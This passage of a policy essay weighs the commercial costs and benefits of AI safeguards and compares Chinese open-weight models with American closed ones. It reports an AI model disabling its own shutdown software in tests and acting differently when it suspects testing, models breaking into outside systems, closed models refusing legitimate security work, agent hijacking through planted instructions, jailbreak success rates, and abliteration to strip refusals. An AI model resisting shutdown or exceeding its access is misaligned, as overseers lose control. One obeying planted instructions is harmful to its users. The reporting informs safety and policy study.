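So far, the effect on releases looks mixed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-affiliated account's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the registration rule took effect. But Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, perhaps because it can earn more if only it can serve the model.

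### What a downloaded copy is worth after a ban

A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can run it without contacting Z.ai, so neither Z.ai nor Beijing can switch the copy off. What the company loses under a later restriction depends on who imposes it:

| Restriction | What the company keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses export licences for new weights | its existing copy, and online access to newer models | newer models to download |
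| The US sanctions the developer | a copy that still runs | support, and possibly the right to pay for or sign new licences |
| The US bars Chinese models from federal contract work | the use of its copy for other customers | the right to use it on that work |

A copy without updates also falls further behind every month. If a model is four months behind the closed frontier when the company downloads it, it will be 16 months behind after a year without a new version. The company can train the copy further on its own data, but this is unlikely to make up for a year of missed releases. The gap may not matter for sorting customer emails, but for long programming projects the company would probably return to a closed model well before the year was over.

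The company can have a model's weights and still not be legally allowed to use them. The MIT licence gives it Z.ai's permission to use GLM-5.2 but cannot override an American law that forbids the use. The Homeland Security order, for example, requires agencies to remove DeepSeek tools that still work. Moonshot's stricter licence adds another risk, because it requires large hosting companies to have a separate agreement, and sanctions could prevent them from signing or paying for it.

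Customers who rent an open-weight model from a host have less protection than those who download it. If the host has to withdraw Kimi, they lose access, just as Fable's users did in June. Where their own government allows it, they can look for a host in another country or, if they have the hardware, download the weights from someone who still has them.

A ban on Chinese weights would not send all of this business back to closed providers either. Amazon's open-weight Ergo is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro but good enough for much routine work, and American restrictions on Chinese models would not apply to it. Companies that want to control their own copy of a model could switch to Ergo, while those that chose Kimi mainly for its price might prefer a cheap closed model such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

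## Whether safeguards also win customers

The evidence so far mostly concerns L, the revenue a provider loses because of its safeguards. B, the revenue it gains because of them, could be small and still offset that loss. In the earlier illustration, Fable's classifiers cost Anthropic about $23 million a quarter. At third-quarter revenue, safeguards would offset that cost if they were the reason customers spent one dollar in every 740, or one in every 73 if the true cost is ten times the estimate.

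Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 and had the most conspicuous safeguards of any large provider, but this doesn't show that safeguards win customers. Its customers may have wanted the best coding model and put up with the restrictions. To find out, a provider would have to offer the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of customers, with a safeguard for only one group, and compare how much each group bought. No provider appears to have published such a trial.

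### Four ways a safeguard could earn money

Some safeguards protect the customer. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, a well-trained AI assistant will ignore them and not send the attacker the customer's passwords. Other safeguards protect everyone else. A bank is safer if criminals can't use Claude to write malware, but it gets that benefit whether it buys Claude or Kimi, so it has little reason to pay extra for the safeguard. The classifiers may also obstruct the bank's own security staff. B should therefore come mainly from safeguards that protect the customer, and L mainly from those that protect other people.

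Safeguards might bring in revenue by lowering customers' liability. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice could be sued, so it might pay more for a model that is less likely to give such advice. Cheaper insurance for companies that use well-protected models would be good evidence of this, but the available evidence concerns Anthropic's own liability, not its customers'. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. Safeguards that prevent lawsuits would save Anthropic money, but B includes only revenue from customers.

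Customers might also pay for safeguards that reduce their own security incidents. The best evidence would be records of break-ins and data leaks at companies that do similar work with different models, but companies rarely publish these. Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds against a model, but not how many attacks a typical customer faces.

Safeguards could make it easier for banks, hospitals and government agencies to approve a model, since their risk departments usually want to see test results, but Chinese developers publish few. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately,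 and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

Test results may soon matter more in federal purchasing. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has an agreement with the agency that manages much of the government's buying to support evaluations during procurement, according to CAISI's parent body, the standards institute NIST. Showing that safeguards bring in revenue would require records of purchases in which the buyer gave them as a reason. But in the best-documented case among regulated buyers, a safeguard, Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, stopped some of them from approving Fable.

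Reputation is the hardest of the four to measure. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards limit what the company can earn from its best models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that mishandling safety could damage its brand and its results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. That warning is much weaker evidence that safety failures hurt sales than an actual fall in sales after a failure would be, if the model and its price had not changed.

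### What government tests found in Chinese models

CAISI's tests are the best evidence that buyers have reason to fear Chinese models. CAISI had published five reports on these models by August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

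NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so publishing the weights does not by itself explain the weak safeguards.

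A difference that large could be worth money to a customer. In one of the tests, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for American models, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reported. Suppose a company's email agent meets ten such attacks a year, and each theft costs the company $20,000. The extra expected loss from using R1 is:

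10 × (37% − 4%) × $20,000 = $66,000 a year

If R1 saved the company $50,000 a year in fees, the company would be better off paying for the American model. But with five attacks a year, the extra loss would be $33,000 and R1 would be the better buy.

By July 2026 much of this advantage had gone. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put each model in charge of a simulated office account with email, a calendar and documents. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

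Its resistance to misuse was uneven. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack from a known software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. These results cover only what a user can get through prompts. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, for example by abliteration, which alters the parts of a model responsible for refusing.

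The most recent of these government tests is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It was much less skilled than the best American models, whose extra safeguards the testers had switched off. Kimi never gained full control of the target with any of the 41 flaws it was given in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5, but Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

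The two institutes tested only Kimi K3's cyber skills, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could hijack a Kimi agent or how much the model censors. Separately, Moonshot began a review after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

Chinese researchers have found problems too. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model behaved better than earlier V4 models, but that after a warning of an imminent shutdown it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested,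 so it might behave differently in normal use. American models also get around restrictions, and two of OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Political censorship is a separate concern. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. A company using the model to sort invoices would probably never notice, but a news service or a school might.

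### Which of these risks self-hosting removes

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without adding any safeguards. Its results therefore describe what a company gets when it hosts these models itself, and self-hosting alone does not solve the problems CAISI found.

| Risk | Does running the weights on your own servers remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach the developer or the Chinese government | yes | renting from a trusted host |
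| The developer alters or withdraws the model | yes, for the copy already downloaded | keeping a second model ready |
| Censorship learned in training | no | further training |
| Attackers hijack an agent | no | limiting what the agent can do, human approval |
| Staff or the public misuse the model | no | adding classifiers and monitoring |
| Hidden flaws in the weights | no | testing, which may miss them |

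Further training can remove at least some censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's models told researchers there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A second model, derived from DeepSeek's, answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A buyer would still have to find out which other subjects the original model distorts.

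Whether weak refusals are a defect depends on the customer. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to add its own safeguards to GLM-5.2. The same model was valuable to Hugging Face's security team because it would work with real attack code.

Not every sale that closed providers gain from distrust of Chinese models counts towards B, either. In a June report, CNAS (2026) warned that widespread use of Chinese AI could give Beijing leverage over other countries and spread its ideology. A buyer who shares that concern would avoid Kimi even if Claude had no safeguards, and could also choose an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo. B includes only customers who would have bought something else if Anthropic had no safeguards. The hijacking tests suggest such customers could exist, and that GLM-5.2 has given them less reason to pay extra for a closed model.

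### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic lost business in a different way, through a dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, it refused to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

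Anthropic understood what the military wanted permission to do and refused on principle. A more precise classifier would not have prevented this refusal, as it might have prevented the false positives that security researchers complain about.

Two courts have reached different results, partly because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate rules. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work the military considered necessary (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon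 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic told investors that holding to these limits had cost it revenue, according to the website Freedom Bunker. It also expects the dispute to affect other buyers. Nolan reports a warning that customers could delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection, whichever side wins in court. Some customers may have chosen Claude because of Anthropic's stand, but no one has published a count.

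The dispute is good evidence that limits on use can cost a provider money, but it does not support premise 6, that the customers go to open-weight models. The Pentagon was very unlikely to replace Claude with a Chinese model, because the Navy had already banned DeepSeek and other American companies were available. An American open-weight model might still appeal to the military, because nobody can remotely alter a copy that the Pentagon has downloaded, and so it would avoid the risk that worried the appeals court.

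### Sacks, the open letter and Amodei's reply

The argument over safeguards became political in July 2026, amid reports that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected to closed models' limits on tasks that Chinese models will do and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). As an example, Sacks cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. This is one person's account, with too little detail to compare the models fairly.

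Sacks is right about tasks that both kinds of model do equally well. If anyone can download a model that explains how a published flaw works, a classifier that stops Claude from explaining it loses customers and protects almost nobody. But a Chinese model that doesn't refuse a task may still fail at it. Kimi K3 never refused to attack Chrome's software, but it never gained full control. Restricting a closed model that succeeds about half the time still denies attackers a capability they can't download. The protection a safeguard gives therefore depends on how far ahead the closed model is at that task.

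Microsoft organised an open letter, dated 24 July, against broad limits on open-weight models, and says more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, the US military and federal research. The signatories wanted the government to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They also argued, as *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) noted, that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen or misused.

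Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Self-interest less easily explains why OpenAI later signed, because the company earns its money mainly from closed models. CNAS pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China, although the models the government was considering restricting were Chinese.

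Anthropic didn't sign. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models because a ban wouldn't address the two dangers that worried him most. The first is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a secret model. The second is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, which a law-abiding American company is unlikely to do.

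Amodei proposed three other measures:

- keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling;
- act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks keeps Chinese developers within a few months of American ones;
- require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. He wants tests to settle such questions case by case.

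Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its profits. In China Daily, Li Yang's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) described Amodei's proposals as a defence of a "closed-source monopoly business model". China Daily is a state newspaper, and China has an interest in selling its models abroad. But the suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic would gain commercially from two of the three measures. Fewer chips would slow Moonshot and Z.ai, and an end to distillation would make Claude harder to copy. Compulsory tests could also burden a small developer more than a company with Anthropic's revenue, though Amodei would exempt less capable models.

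The main evidence against the charge is that Amodei opposed the ban on business use, the measure that would have most directly brought Anthropic customers. Mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic. Even a commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false. Testers can check whether Kimi K3 will help with an attack, and CAISI's result doesn't depend on who benefits from it.

CNAS takes a position between a ban and doing nothing. It wants the government to collect more evidence about Chinese models so that agencies and companies can manage the risks. It also wants the government to act directly against China's AI developers, which it accuses of using smuggled chips and copying American models.

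### When competition weakens safeguards

A provider will be tempted to loosen a safeguard when customers notice the restriction, can easily switch, and would not themselves suffer from the misuse it prevents. Imagine two closed providers that each earn 100 with strict safeguards. If one loosens its safeguards alone, it takes 10 from the other but expects to lose 4 through incidents, such as lawsuits. If both loosen, neither gains customers and each loses 4. One provider's earnings are then:

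| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider stays strict** | 100 | 90 |
| **Provider loosens** | 106 | 96 |

The provider earns 6 more by loosening, whatever the rival does. Both therefore loosen and earn 96, although they would have earned 100 if both had stayed strict. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else. A rule that kept both strict would leave the companies and the public better off.

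Competition can instead strengthen safeguards that protect the buyer. If customers could see which agents were hardest to hijack, providers would have a reason to improve that protection, as Z.ai may already have done with GLM-5.2. Published tests like CAISI's help buyers compare agents.

Anthropic's behaviour partly fits the example. It began exempting customers from its data retention rule within two weeks of OpenAI's promise to keep offering zero retention, and it loosened Fable's classifiers after complaints. But it also made the classifiers more precise, and competition can push a company to improve its safeguards in this way as well as to accept more risk.

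Anthropic announced the six-week training delay without waiting for its rivals, a month after thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the company would slow its development only if the whole industry did. A delay that short is a limited test of that conclusion.

### Common rules when the weights are public

Open-weight models make a common rule less attractive to the companies it binds. If the rule keeps both closed providers strict, some of their customers may leave for an open-weight model. A provider that loses 2 earns 98, still more than the 96 it would earn if both loosened. But if each loses 7, it earns 93 and would prefer no rule. Industry support for strict safeguards therefore becomes harder to keep as open-weight models get closer to matching closed ones in a restricted field.

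No rule can control the existing copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but rules for closed models can still delay attackers' access to newer abilities. In cybersecurity, the current lag between closed and open-weight models would give defenders six to seven months to find and fix the flaws that the newest closed models can exploit. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, restricting the closed one mostly obstructs legitimate users. There is then a good case for lifting the restriction, which is different from loosening it early to win customers.

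A longer delay would require rules for open-weight releases too. A government could require tests before a developer publishes new weights, and the testers would have to assume that users will remove any refusals. Old weights would remain available, but they would fall further behind the defences that newer models help to build. In biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years, testing only after publication could be too late.

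American law alone can't do this because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it would also be in China's interest. China's national safety framework already covers the risk that models may deceive testers or get around controls, but SemiAnalysis found that it sets no binding duties for developers based on how capable their models are.

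Beijing's intentions are unclear. In July, President Xi Jinping urged a conference audience to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), which argued that limits might now be necessary. Open-weight releases have continued, although people have predicted a crackdown ever since DeepSeek-R1, as Webster (2026) pointed out in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*
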